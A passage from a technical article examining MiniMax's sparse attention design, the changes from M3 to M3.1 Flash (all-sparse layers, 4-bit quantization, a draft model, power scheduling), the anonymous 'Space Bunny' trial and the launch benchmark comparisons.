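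MiniMax's kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, loops over key-value blocks instead of queries. It loads one block, gathers all the queries that selected it and processes them together before moving on. When the model reads *N* tokens of input, each query picks 16 of the *N*/128 blocks, so an average of 2,048 queries in each group select each block. Lai and colleagues estimate that this raises the ratio of operations to bytes to two-thirds of the block size, or about 85 operations per byte. Gathering queries also makes better use of the GPU's matrix units. One query supplies only 16 rows, one for each head, so the kernel packs eight queries together to fill a tile of 128 rows.

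This order creates a difficulty, because a query's attention weights must add up to one across all 16 of its blocks, and the chip now handles those blocks at different times. For each block *s*, the kernel saves a partial output *o*ₛ and the sum *Z*ₛ of the exponentials in that block (as a logarithm, to avoid very large numbers). A second kernel combines them:

output = Σₛ (*Z*ₛ / *Z*) *o*ₛ, where *Z* = Σₛ *Z*ₛ

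Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if the chip had processed all 16 blocks at once. Queries select some blocks far more often than others. Nearly every query selects the first block of the text, which would keep one part of the chip busy long after the others had finished. A scheduler therefore splits the queries for a frequently selected block into groups of up to about 4,096 and spreads the groups across the chip.

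Finding the top 16 blocks also needs a fast kernel. MiniMax's kernel uses the raw scores, because converting them into weights would not change their order. At 128K tokens, it took 0.78 milliseconds on an H800, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, compared with 3.97 milliseconds for the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

MiniMax says its attention kernel is more than four times as fast as two open-source alternatives, Flash-Sparse-Attention and flash-moba, when the attention heads are arranged as in M3. The cloud provider Fireworks AI wrote its own kernel for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, and that kernel also loads each selected block once in the outer loop. Fireworks AI's *Optimizing MiniMax M3 Sparse Attention on NVIDIA Blackwell* explains that sparse attention reads memory in irregular patterns that often cancel out the theoretical speedup.

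### The test against full attention

Lai and colleagues compared three versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active. Each version trained on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video. The first used full grouped-query attention throughout. The second used MSA from the start, after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third trained with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to MSA for the last 400 billion, including a warm-up of 40 billion tokens.

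| Benchmark | Subject | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 75.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| LongVideoBench | Long videos | 38.5 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | Retrieval | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
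| RULER, 32K tokens | Retrieval | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that used MSA from the start beat full attention on 24 of the paper's 30 benchmarks. The converted model won 14, lost 15 and tied one. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model trained sparsely from the start can adapt its representations to sparse attention. They may be right, but there was only one training run of each kind, so even a gain as large as the one on VisualWebBench (55.6 to 68.4) could partly be chance.

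Many of these results are weak evidence about block selection, because a typical MMLU or GSM8K question fits within 2,048 tokens, so MSA reads all of it. The long retrieval tests are more informative. MiniMax trained the converted model on about 140 billion more tokens of long text and tested it at 128K tokens, where each group reads 1.6% of the context. It scored 72.12 on RULER, compared with 72.00 for full attention. On HELMET, a set of more realistic long-text tasks, it scored 45.93, compared with 46.53 for full attention. The paper reports speed at a million tokens but no quality results beyond 128K.

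In a separate comparison, Lai and colleagues replaced the indexer with a fixed sliding-window pattern of the same total size, which always included the first block and the most recent tokens. Throughout training, this model was worse at predicting the text of agentic tasks than the one with the indexer.

At a million tokens on H800 chips, MSA ran prefill 14.2 times as fast as full attention did with the same heads, and decode 7.6 times as fast. Both speedups are well below the 28.4-fold reduction in arithmetic. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra work of selecting blocks, gathering queries and balancing the load, and to less regular memory access.

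The amount of data the chip reads gives a simpler explanation for the decode speedup. To produce one token, a full-attention layer reads 1,024 stored numbers for every token in the context: a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each of the four key-value heads. An MSA layer reads one index key of 128 numbers for every token, plus the selected blocks. If all these numbers have the same precision, MSA reads 7.9 times less data at a million tokens, which is close to the measured speedup, and the reduction can never exceed eightfold.

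### MiniMax's figures for M3 over M2

MiniMax advertises different speedups for M3. The MiniMax model card lists prefill as 9 times and decode as 15 times as fast as on M2 at a million tokens. A diagram that the company's research lead posted before the launch gave 9.7× and 15.6×, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026). These figures compare M3 with M2, an older model that has a different shape and a context window too short to hold a million tokens. The paper's 14.2× and 7.6× compare two kinds of attention with identical heads.

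M2's design probably explains why decode gains more than prefill in the comparison with M2 but less in the paper's comparison. M2 has eight key-value heads per layer, so for each new token it reads twice as much cache as the paper's full-attention baseline. Doubling the paper's 7.6× decode gain gives about 15×. Prefill depends more on arithmetic, and M2's full attention takes a quarter fewer operations than the baseline's because it has 48 query heads per layer instead of 64. That leaves less computation to save, and M3's three full-attention layers reduce the prefill gain further.

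MiniMax's claim that M3 needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token is harder to reproduce. With a million tokens of context, M2 would need about 1.6 trillion operations to produce one token, nearly all of them in attention. M3 would need about 214 billion, roughly an eighth as many, with 103 billion in its three full-attention layers, 65 billion in its 57 sparse layers and 46 billion for its active parameters. The launch post doesn't show the calculation, but MiniMax may have counted only the sparse layers, since each takes about a twenty-third of the operations of one M2 attention layer.

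### The KV cache stays the same size

MSA reduces how much of the KV cache the chip reads for each token, but it does not shrink the cache itself. The indexer may choose any block for the next token, so the software has to keep them all. NVIDIA also notes that M3 does not compress its keys and values. M3's cache is smaller than M2's because M3 has fewer key-value heads.

MSA needs a little more memory because it also stores the index keys, which add 128 numbers per token to the 1,024 that each layer already keeps. In M3's 57 sparse layers, the index keys would take about 7.7 GB for a full million-token window at 8 bits per number, on top of the 64 GB for keys and values.

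Deleting blocks that the indexer rarely selects would save memory, but a passage that is useless now may well be needed later. Lufkin and colleagues found that in long works of fiction, most of the attention for any one query went to a small set of stored tokens, but over many later queries these sets added up to a substantial part of the cache.

### What happens when the indexer misses a block

Attention on the selected blocks is exact, so any accuracy a sparse model loses comes from the selection, as *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) points out. Suppose a user asks when a contract can be cancelled, and one group ranks the block with the cancellation clause 17th, too low to be selected. That group's heads in that layer give the clause no weight, whereas full attention would have given it some. Their weights still add up to one over the selected blocks, and nothing in the output marks the omission.

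Missing a relevant block once is often harmless, because another group or a later layer may select it, and the indexer chooses again for the next token. Questions that depend on many scattered passages are harder. For example, a model needs information from nearly all of a long document to find its most common words. On RULER's two tasks of this kind, MiniMax's converted model scored 45.00 at 128K tokens, against 46.35 for full attention. It scored higher than full attention at finding several specific facts, with 98.87 against 96.63.

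An outside attempt to use the method went much worse. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention*, describe how their team, based mainly at Tencent, converted OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced its eight full-attention layers with MSA-style layers and kept the other 24, which use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens. After training on 50 billion tokens, the converted model's average on mathematics, general and programming benchmarks was within 0.2 points of the original design's. They then tried four ways of extending it to 64K tokens. These are the RULER scores for the one that did best at 64K:

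| Context (tokens) | Full attention | MSA-style conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 93.87 | 95.21 |
| 8K | 89.86 | 89.29 |
| 16K | 84.53 | 73.68 |
| 32K | 80.04 | 63.44 |
| 64K | 71.95 | 48.06 |

All four versions followed the same pattern, and the gap at 64K was at least 23.9 points, far from MiniMax's near-tie at 128K. However, the conditions differed. OLMo-3 does not use grouped queries, so Zhu and colleagues had to choose how to group its heads. They trained each version on 33 to 50 billion tokens at 64K, whereas MiniMax used 400 billion for its conversion and another 140 billion for long texts. They also had to guess parts of the recipe, because MiniMax's paper leaves out the learning rates for the warm-up and sparse stages, the text length used in the long-context training, and whether the warm-up has to be repeated for that training.

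Block selection itself was probably not the cause, since Zhu and colleagues got 74.10 at 64K, slightly more than full attention, with a different block selector that learns directly from next-token errors. The more likely cause is the training of the indexer, which seems to need either more data than they used or details that MiniMax has not published. Their result does not show that M3 or M3.1 Flash has the same weakness, but it gives anyone who wants to convert another model less reason to rely on MiniMax's finding of near-equal quality. Lai and colleagues themselves leave a remaining gap in long-context retrieval to future work, and suggest longer sparse training, more blocks per query or a more elaborate indexer to close it.

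### How other sparse attention methods differ

Like MSA, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) uses a learned indexer and exact attention on what it selects, but it selects individual tokens. Its indexer has several heads. According to *AttentionIndex* (2026), each head compares its query with a token's index key and replaces any negative result with zero, and the indexer adds up the results using weights that depend on the current token. All query heads then read the same selected tokens, whereas in MSA each group of query heads has its own selection. DSA also uses less cache memory because it works on compressed keys and values, which MSA does not. MSA reads blocks of neighbouring tokens, which are faster to fetch, and its standard grouped-query layout makes it easier to reuse existing software.

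Selecting whole blocks seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. *HySparse2* (2026) compares selecting blocks of 64 tokens with selecting single tokens, in otherwise identical models that select 1,024 tokens each. Single-token selection scored 56.13 on a newer version of RULER, against 49.56 for blocks, and 34.92 against 29.38 on a test of following links in a graph. Blocks were slightly ahead on some other tests, including BBH. The paper suggests that agents are especially affected, because the information they need is scattered over many turns, and keeping one useful token means selecting the rest of its block as well. The effect was smaller in MiniMax's own trials, which did not include single-token selection. When Lai and colleagues increased the block size from 32 to 128 tokens and kept the total number of selected tokens the same, the RULER score fell from 66.1 to 64.6 at 32K but rose from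 72.5 to 73.8 at 8K.

MiniMax wrote at M3's launch that MSA divides the context "more precisely" than DSA and MoBA, another block-based method. The claim is reasonable for MoBA, which uses much larger blocks, ranks them by their average key and trains its selection only through next-token errors. It doesn't seem to apply to DSA, which picks single tokens.

An earlier DeepSeek design, Native Sparse Attention, is closer to MSA because it also selects blocks. It runs two more branches, one over compressed summaries of the text and one over a sliding window of recent tokens, and a learned gate mixes the three results. Of these three branches, MSA has only block selection. According to Hugging Face's article, DeepSeek's later CSA, used in its V4 models, also selects blocks but runs attention on compressed keys and values.

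## What changed in the design between M3 and M3.1 Flash

M3.1 Flash is a faster revision of M3 with the same number of parameters. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B* (杨, 2026) lists three changes: sparse attention throughout the model, quantization-aware training, and "power-aware scheduling", which concerns MiniMax's machines more than the model. vLLM adds a fourth, a small draft model for speculative decoding.

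| | M3 | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 428 / 23 billion | 428 / 23 billion |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Input | Text, images, video | Text, images, video |
| Attention layers | 3 full, 57 sparse | All sparse |
| Routed experts | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Shared expert | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Stored keys and values | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Size of the weights | 451.5 GB | 250.1 GB |
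| Draft model | From other companies | Supplied with the model |

The M3 column describes the 8-bit version of M3's weights. MiniMax kept video input in M3.1 Flash. Unsloth's guide lists text, images and video as inputs, and Unsloth's download page gives the same model type as M3's configuration file. M3.1 Flash replaces M3's three reasoning modes with adaptive reasoning that has five levels of effort.

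### Sparse attention in every layer

According to 凤凰网科技, MiniMax replaced M3's three full-attention layers with sparse-attention layers like the other 57. The change requires three more indexers, which add only about 12 million parameters to 428 billion.

The effect on computation can be estimated from the formulas that Lai and colleagues published for the method. At a million tokens, a sparse layer needs 1/28.4 of the arithmetic of a full one. Measured in full layers, the attention arithmetic is then

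M3: 3 + 57 / 28.4 ≈ 5.0

M3.1 Flash: 60 / 28.4 ≈ 2.1

Replacing M3's three full-attention layers, which made up about 60% of its attention arithmetic, cuts the total by a calculated 58%. The calculation assumes that M3.1 Flash has 60 layers with M3's head counts and block settings, and it leaves out the time the chip spends fetching data.

The saving depends heavily on text length. The last column of this table also counts the two operations the model performs per active parameter for every token it reads.

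| Input (tokens) | Attention in M3 (full layers) | Attention in M3.1 Flash (full layers) | Reduction in attention arithmetic | Reduction in all arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 32,768 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 21% | 3% |
| 131,072 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 43% | 10% |
| 1,048,576 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 58% | 38% |

This change barely helps with short questions, but it matters for agents and large codebases. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that these uses are pushing contexts from tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands, where attention becomes the most computationally demanding part of the model. Attention takes more arithmetic than the active parameters once the context passes about 270,000 tokens in M3 and about 680,000 in M3.1 Flash.

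The saving is smaller in decode, where reading data matters more than arithmetic. A sparse layer still reads an index key for every token in the context, and these keys add up to an eighth of the data that full attention reads. The three full-attention layers therefore accounted for about 29% of M3's cache reads at a million tokens, and making them sparse cuts total cache reads by about 26%.

MiniMax has not explained why M3 kept three full layers or why it could remove them in M3.1 Flash. One plausible reason for keeping them is that the first layer has little information for selecting blocks. Its input is each token's own vector, before attention has added anything from the surrounding text. If the word "it" appears twice, the first layer starts from the same vector both times, even though the two may refer to different things. Full attention can spread its weight over the whole text at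 this stage, whereas an indexer must select 16 blocks. In M3.1 Flash, a distant passage can influence a token only if an indexer in some layer selects its block.

M3 mixed full and sparse attention layers, but M3.1 Flash has only one kind. The change also goes against a trend that Tan and colleagues found in 59 records of model releases, toward designs that combine different kinds of attention in different layers.

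### Training the model for 4-bit numbers

MiniMax moved the routed experts to W4A4 but left the shared expert at higher precision. A likely reason is that rounding errors in the shared expert would affect every token, while quantizing it would save little space because it makes up less than 1% of the parameters.

Both the indexer and the main branch of attention went from what 凤凰网科技 calls Q8KV8 to Q8KV4. The queries stay at 8 bits, and the stored keys and values drop to 4. The 4-bit cache reduces memory use and data transfer, but vLLM's program for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still does the attention multiplications at 8 bits, expanding the 4-bit numbers just beforehand.

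On 23 June 2026, NVIDIA released a version of M3 that it had quantized, or rounded to fewer bits, after MiniMax finished training the model. For M3.1 Flash, MiniMax used quantization-aware training, which, according to Unsloth, covered attention and the routed experts.

MiniMax has not described its procedure, but in the usual version of this technique, the training software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight. Before each calculation, it rounds the weight to the nearest value the 4-bit format can represent, and the model uses the rounded value to make its prediction. The software then measures the prediction's error and adjusts the high-precision copy.

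In NVFP4, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, multiplied by its group's scale factor. If the scale factor is 0.05, a weight of 0.13 divides to 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the model computes with 0.15. If this makes its predictions worse, training may lower the stored weight to 0.12. That divides to 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the model now computes with 0.10. Other weights can adjust at the same time to compensate for the remaining error.

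Rounding, like picking the top 16 blocks, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The standard solution is to compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. This is mathematically incorrect but works well in practice, because many small adjustments to a weight eventually change the value it rounds to.

Keys and values need the same treatment. Unlike weights, they are computed anew for every text, so training has to round them as the model computes them. The index keys are probably the most sensitive to rounding. A small error in a value slightly changes an average, but a small error in an index key can move a block from 16th place to 17th, so the model skips all 128 of its tokens. If MiniMax rounded the index keys during training, the indexer could learn to leave a wider margin between useful and useless blocks.

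### What 4 bits save in memory

The size of the KV cache follows from the shape of the model. With 60 layers, four key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and each value, one token adds

60 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 61,440 numbers

That comes to about 64 GB for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens at 8 bits per number. NVFP4 stores scale factors alongside its 4-bit numbers, so it needs about 36 GB instead of 32 GB (or about 35 GB for one million tokens).

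The index keys, which these figures leave out, shrink from 7.7 GB in M3 to 4.5 GB in M3.1 Flash. M3.1 Flash has three more layers with an indexer, but it stores each key in fewer bits. Including the index keys, the total falls from about 72 GB to about 41 GB.

The weights shrink by 201 GB. Roughly 194 GB of that comes from moving the routed experts from an 8-bit format to NVFP4.

Smaller weights and smaller caches together let a provider serve more conversations at once. In vLLM's example, four NVIDIA B300 chips can hold 28 conversations of 256K tokens each with M3 and an 8-bit cache, and 76 with M3.1 Flash, or 2.7 times as many. The smaller caches account for a factor of 1.8, because each conversation needs about 9 GB instead of 16 GB. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the memory that the smaller weights free up.

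### The draft model

M3.1 Flash comes with a DSpark draft model for speculative decoding. M3's users had to get a draft model elsewhere. M3's configuration file lists modules for predicting several tokens ahead, but MiniMax didn't release their weights, according to the documentation for LMCache, a program that manages KV caches. In June, vLLM (2026) gave an example using a draft model from the company Inferact. NVIDIA released a DSpark model for M3 on 22 July.

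The benefit depends on how often the large model accepts the proposals. If it accepts each one with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *k* tokens, one pass of the large model produces on average

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ tokens

The large model keeps proposals only up to the first one it rejects, and always adds one token of its own. vLLM's example for M3 sets *k* to 3, and its command for M3.1 Flash on NVIDIA chips sets it to 7. With an acceptance rate of 80%, that gives 3.0 and 4.2 tokens per pass. At 60%, the figures are 2.2 and 2.5, so long drafts are worthwhile only if the draft model predicts well. (In reality, the acceptance rate varies with the text, and is typically higher for predictable text such as computer code.)

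The speedup is smaller than you would expect from these numbers. The large model checks up to eight positions at once. The router may send each position to different experts, so the chip has to read more weights per pass. This extra reading matters less on a busy server, which already reads most of the experts to serve other users.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September paper on a competing model, described the same combination of a 4-bit KV cache and DSpark before MiniMax did. DeepSeek's model reduces the work of attention further by reusing keys, values and selections across layers and running its indexer in stages. M3.1 Flash runs a separate scan of the whole context in every layer.

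### Power-aware scheduling

Power-aware scheduling changes how MiniMax runs its machines. 凤凰网科技 describes it as fine-grained allocation of power among the computing cards to keep them working at a high rate. MiniMax has not published the method.

A data centre can supply only so much electricity to a group of chips, and a chip slows its clock when it reaches its power limit. A faster clock directly speeds up prefill, but a slightly slower one slows decode only a little, because decode depends mainly on memory. A scheduler can therefore shift power from chips that are waiting to chips that are calculating.

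Suppose two chips share 2,000 watts equally, and the scheduler moves 200 watts from the decode chip to the prefill chip. Power rises roughly with the cube of the clock speed, because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. The prefill chip therefore gets 20% more power but runs only about 6% faster. Total throughput rises, although the model performs the same calculations and gives the same answers.

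The cube rule also limits what power scheduling can achieve. Doubling a chip's speed would take about eight times the power, so the gain is likely to be a modest percentage. Power scheduling is also not part of the weights, so someone who downloads M3.1 Flash gets the sparse layers, the 4-bit experts and the draft model, but has to arrange the scheduling separately.

### Can these changes explain MiniMax's speed claims?

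MiniMax says that M3.1 Flash makes online inference "nearly three times faster" but does not name the baseline, which is presumably M3. It reports a median output speed of more than 170 tokens per second in everyday use and says speeds can exceed 200. If the speedup refers to output speed, M3 would have produced about 60 tokens per second.

"More aggressive sparsity", which MiniMax credits for the improvement, can't be the main explanation for everyday use. Each sparse layer still selects 16 blocks, as in M3, so the added sparsity seems to consist of the three converted layers, which make almost no difference to a conversation of a few thousand tokens.

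The 4-bit weights reduce memory reads at every context length. To generate one token for a single user, the chip reads about 24 GB of active weights in M3 and 18 GB in M3.1 Flash. The total falls by a quarter rather than half because only about 13 of the 23 billion active parameters are in routed experts. With the cache included, the chip reads 17.9 GB instead of 24.2 GB at 32,768 tokens of context, and 22.3 GB instead of 34.7 GB at a million. If memory speed alone determined output speed, M3.1 Flash would be 1.35 times as fast as M3 at 32,768 tokens and 1.6 times as fast at a million.

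In practice, servers process many users together, so they read most of the experts in each pass, whatever the length of the text. The routed experts are 1.8 times smaller in M3.1 Flash. Each user also needs a separate cache, and the sparse layers and the 4-bit format together reduce cache reads by a factor of up to 2.4. The gain per pass depends on the mix of expert and cache reads. It could approach a factor of 2.4, but these two changes can't bring it to three.

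Prefill speeds up by about as much. On a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, M3.1 Flash would process an input of 8,192 tokens about 1.35 times as fast as M3 and a full context window about 1.9 times as fast.

The draft model could account for the rest of the speedup. How much it adds depends on how MiniMax served M3, which the company has not said. If M3 already used speculative decoding, switching from three proposed tokens to seven at an 80% acceptance rate would increase the tokens per pass by a factor of 1.4. Combined with a gain of 1.35 to 2.4 times from the other changes, that would make M3.1 Flash 1.9 to 3.4 times as fast, not counting the time needed to read any extra experts. A nearly threefold speedup is therefore plausible on a busy server, but most of it would come from 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding.

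MiniMax's "online inference" could also refer to the total number of tokens its machines process, rather than output speed. That reading would fit well with vLLM's figure of 2.7 times as many conversations on the same chips. A provider can also raise the speed each user sees without changing the model, by putting fewer users on each machine, at a higher cost per token, or by buying faster chips.

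### What MiniMax has not published

The launch post contains no ablations, which are experiments that remove or reverse one change at a time to measure its effect. It doesn't give the accuracy of M3.1 Flash with three full-attention layers, with an 8-bit cache, or without quantization-aware training. MiniMax reports higher scores than M3's, but the sparser attention and lower-precision numbers could still have reduced accuracy if further training raised it by more. The June paper on MiniMax Sparse Attention tests a different, smaller model, so it doesn't measure the effects of these changes on M3.1 Flash either.

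With the released weights, outsiders can test the effect of the 4-bit cache by running M3.1 Flash with an 8-bit cache and comparing the answers, although a model that has adapted to 4-bit rounding may not show how much the rounding originally degraded the answers. They cannot test the change to the first three layers in the same way. The later layers have adapted to that change, so switching the first three back to full attention would create a combination that MiniMax may never have trained.

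MiniMax has also not disclosed the training data, the number of training tokens, the computing power it used, or whether M3.1 Flash started from M3's weights. The identical parameter counts and the four and a half months between the launches suggest that it did. If so, MiniMax could have converted the three layers with the warm-up method that Lai and colleagues describe, and made M3.1 Flash for a small fraction of M3's training cost. The company has not published a training cost for either model.

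## The launch of 19 October 2026 and the scores MiniMax reported

MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on the evening of 19 October 2026. By then, developers had been using an early version for almost four weeks, at first without knowing which company had made it.

### The anonymous trial as "Space Bunny"

On 23 September, an anonymous maker released a free preview of a model called Space Bunny Alpha on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many makers' models through one API. The next day, the model processed 6.8 trillion tokens on the programming platform OpenCode, more than any other model there, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026). 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax即将发布新模型M3.1 Flash，官方认领Space Bunny*, reported that within three days the model led both platforms in daily token use, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

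Developers soon suspected MiniMax because of the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies use different tokenizers, so the same sentence might be 17 tokens with one and 21 with another. An API usually reports the number of tokens in each request, even when it hides the model's maker. If the counts match one company's on a wide range of texts, the model almost certainly uses that company's tokenizer. Community testers found such a match with MiniMax's models, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 最新模型 M3.1-Flash-Preview 上线* (2026). This was strong evidence that MiniMax had made the model, but another company could have reused the tokenizer from MiniMax's open models.

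On 28 September, MiniMax opened a public test of M3.1-Flash-Preview while Space Bunny was still anonymous. It claimed Space Bunny as its own on 19 October, first in a short video captioned "Welcome back, Space Bunny" and a few hours later in the launch post.

MiniMax's launch post puts Space Bunny's total at more than 200 trillion tokens. OpenRouter counted 56.7 trillion and ranked the model first for ten days in a row, according to 雷峰网's *大肥鱼遇劲敌*. MiniMax does not break down the other 143 trillion or so, but OpenCode could account for them. At 6.8 trillion a day, OpenCode would have needed three weeks to reach that number, assuming the two platforms' counts do not overlap.

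### What the usage figures show

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* orders models by the tokens they process, which is a poor measure of how many people use a model or how well it works. Because an agent resends its history at every step, a model that takes 80 steps to do what another does in 50 can use about two and a half times as many tokens, so the less efficient model can rank higher. If the average task used 3.5 million tokens, as M2.5's did on SWE-Bench Verified, Space Bunny's 200 trillion tokens would cover about 57 million tasks, including failed ones.

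The trial was also free. At the prices MiniMax set in October, 200 trillion input tokens would have cost developers $3 million if all were cached and $30 million if none were. Free access had helped an earlier MiniMax model, M2.5, in the same way. Dataconomy attributes part of that model's quick rise on OpenRouter in February to promotions by two programming tools, Kilo Code and Cline, which were offering it free.

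In an anonymous trial the year before, the model's creator logged users' prompts and the model's replies for feedback and training, according to OpenRouter's *Sonoma Dusk Alpha* (2025). That model was an early version of Grok 4 Fast. If Space Bunny ran on similar terms, MiniMax received a very large collection of real programming tasks in return for the free computing.

The trial is still some evidence of quality. Curiosity explains one day in first place better than ten in a row, because developers lose time when a model's code does not work, even if the model is free. Nobody chose Space Bunny for MiniMax's reputation, which was not especially strong for text models. The trial also showed that MiniMax could serve the model to a very large number of users at once. Usage at full price would be better evidence of what the model is worth to developers. Space Bunny was also an early version,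 so their experience with it may not reflect how the released model performs.

### The launch comparison

MiniMax published its benchmark scores alongside those of several competitors. 爱范儿's *全网霸屏的神秘太空兔揭晓，来自MiniMax新模型* (2026) gives the fullest account of the comparison. The main competitor is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, an update that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 17 October, two days before MiniMax's launch. The comparison also includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and two models from Chinese companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

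| Benchmark | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 50.3 | 45.8 | – |
| BankerToolBench | 76.2 | – | 76.2 | – | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | – |
| OSWorld V2 | 61.7 | 54.3 (possibly the September version) | – | – | Kimi K3: 58.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 29.6 | – | – | about 30.6 | Claude Opus 5.5: about 38 |
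| CyberGym | 82.2 | – | – | 83.6 | GLM-5.3: 84.5; Kimi K3: 80.0 |
| LOCA-Bench 256K | 60.3 | – | – | 60.0 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.4 | slightly lower | – | – | – |
| "SWE Refore Bench" | 23.0 | less than half of 23.0 | – | – | – |

A dash means that neither the text of MiniMax's post nor the press accounts quote a score.

M3 has no column for the same reason. 凤凰网's *不到72小时，DeepSeek和MiniMax双双交卷，Flash集体挑战旗舰* (2026) reports a clear improvement over M3 in programming, cybersecurity and complex agentic tasks, but gives no M3 scores. When MiniMax presented M3 in June, it used different benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, OmniDocBench (for reading documents) and Claw-Eval (for agents). It is therefore hard to measure the "generational leap" MiniMax announced in October from its own published scores, although outside testers also found a large improvement. OSWorld-Verified and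 OSWorld V2 are different tests, so M3's higher score on OSWorld-Verified does not indicate a decline.

### Business workflows: AutomationBench and BankerToolBench

Zapier, whose software connects other companies' online services, built AutomationBench. Its 600 tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, customer service, finance and human resources. The model has to complete a whole business process by calling tools in several systems. A typical process might start with a customer's complaint, continue with a search for the order in the sales system, and end with a refund and a reply.

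M3.1 Flash scored 62.2, the highest score in MiniMax's comparison and 1.7 points above DeepSeek, a lead of about ten tasks out of 600. If the two models had different outcomes on 120 of the tasks, a ten-task lead would mean that M3.1 Flash succeeded on 65 of those and DeepSeek on 55. A coin tossed 120 times would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten. The order of the two models could easily change if MiniMax ran the test again.

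M3.1 Flash's lead over the American models is much too large to be chance. *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, gives scores of 50.3 for Opus 5 and 45.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. M3.1 Flash finished about 70 more tasks than Opus 5 and nearly 100 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large lead is unusual in MiniMax's comparison, though. M3.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.4 points of each other on all four of the other benchmarks that have a score for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 ties with M3.1 Flash on BankerToolBench, which tests fairly similar skills.

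The lead has at least two plausible explanations. MiniMax and DeepSeek may have trained their models on many tasks like those in AutomationBench, in which case M3.1 Flash is really better at this kind of work. Or the American models may have run with settings that suited them less well. M3.1 Flash's effort setting alone does not explain the lead, because the model scored 52.8 at its lowest setting, still slightly above Opus 5.

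According to 爱范儿, M3.1 Flash scored 62.8 at the highest setting, compared with 62.2 in the main table. The difference is about four tasks and may come from a second run. MiniMax also uses two names for the benchmark. In the text of its post, MiniMax calls it "AutomationBench-AA" and ranks M3.1 Flash "among the top performers" without giving a score. The suffix probably refers to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that uses it for its own versions of benchmarks. If so, the ranking and the score of 62.2 may come from different tests.

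BankerToolBench applies the same idea to banking. According to MiniMax, it requires multi-step planning, keeping figures consistent across documents and files, following financial rules, and using the output of one tool as the input of the next. For example, if a model changes a revenue forecast in a spreadsheet, it also has to update every figure in a presentation that depends on it. M3.1 Flash and Opus 5 both scored 76.2. In its post, MiniMax does not give the number of tasks or explain how the benchmark awards points, so 76.2 could mean that the model completed 76% of the tasks, or that it met 76% of the requirements on average and made some mistake in most tasks, which would be much less useful to a bank.

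### Programming: DeepSWE and a benchmark with an unclear name

The DeepSWE score is the share of programming tasks that a model resolves without help, from understanding the existing code to testing its own changes. M3.1 Flash resolved 73.7%, compared with 77.0% for DeepSeek, 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The score rises when the model reasons for longer. 爱范儿 reports 68.1% at "high" effort, 72.1% at "xhigh" and 73.7% at "max", so the score in MiniMax's table comes from the highest setting.

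The differences between M3.1 Flash, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, because even with 500 tasks, a score of 73.7% would have a standard error of about two points. DeepSeek's lead is larger, but one run of each model would not firmly establish it. Some press accounts made the order look clearer than it is. 凤凰网, for example, rounds M3.1 Flash's score up to 74 and ranks the model second to DeepSeek, although Opus 5 scored slightly higher.

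智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026) reports another programming score, 23.0 on "SWE Refore Bench", which is more than twice DeepSeek's, and describes the benchmark as a test of code repair. The name looks like a misprint. It may be meant to say "Refactor", but refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, which would not fit the description very well. The text of MiniMax's post does not mention the benchmark. If the score is right, it would be M3.1 Flash's largest relative lead over DeepSeek and some evidence against the common view that DeepSeek's model is better at programming. The score is best left out of comparisons until someone identifies the test.

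### Using a computer: OSWorld V2 and Agents' Last Exam

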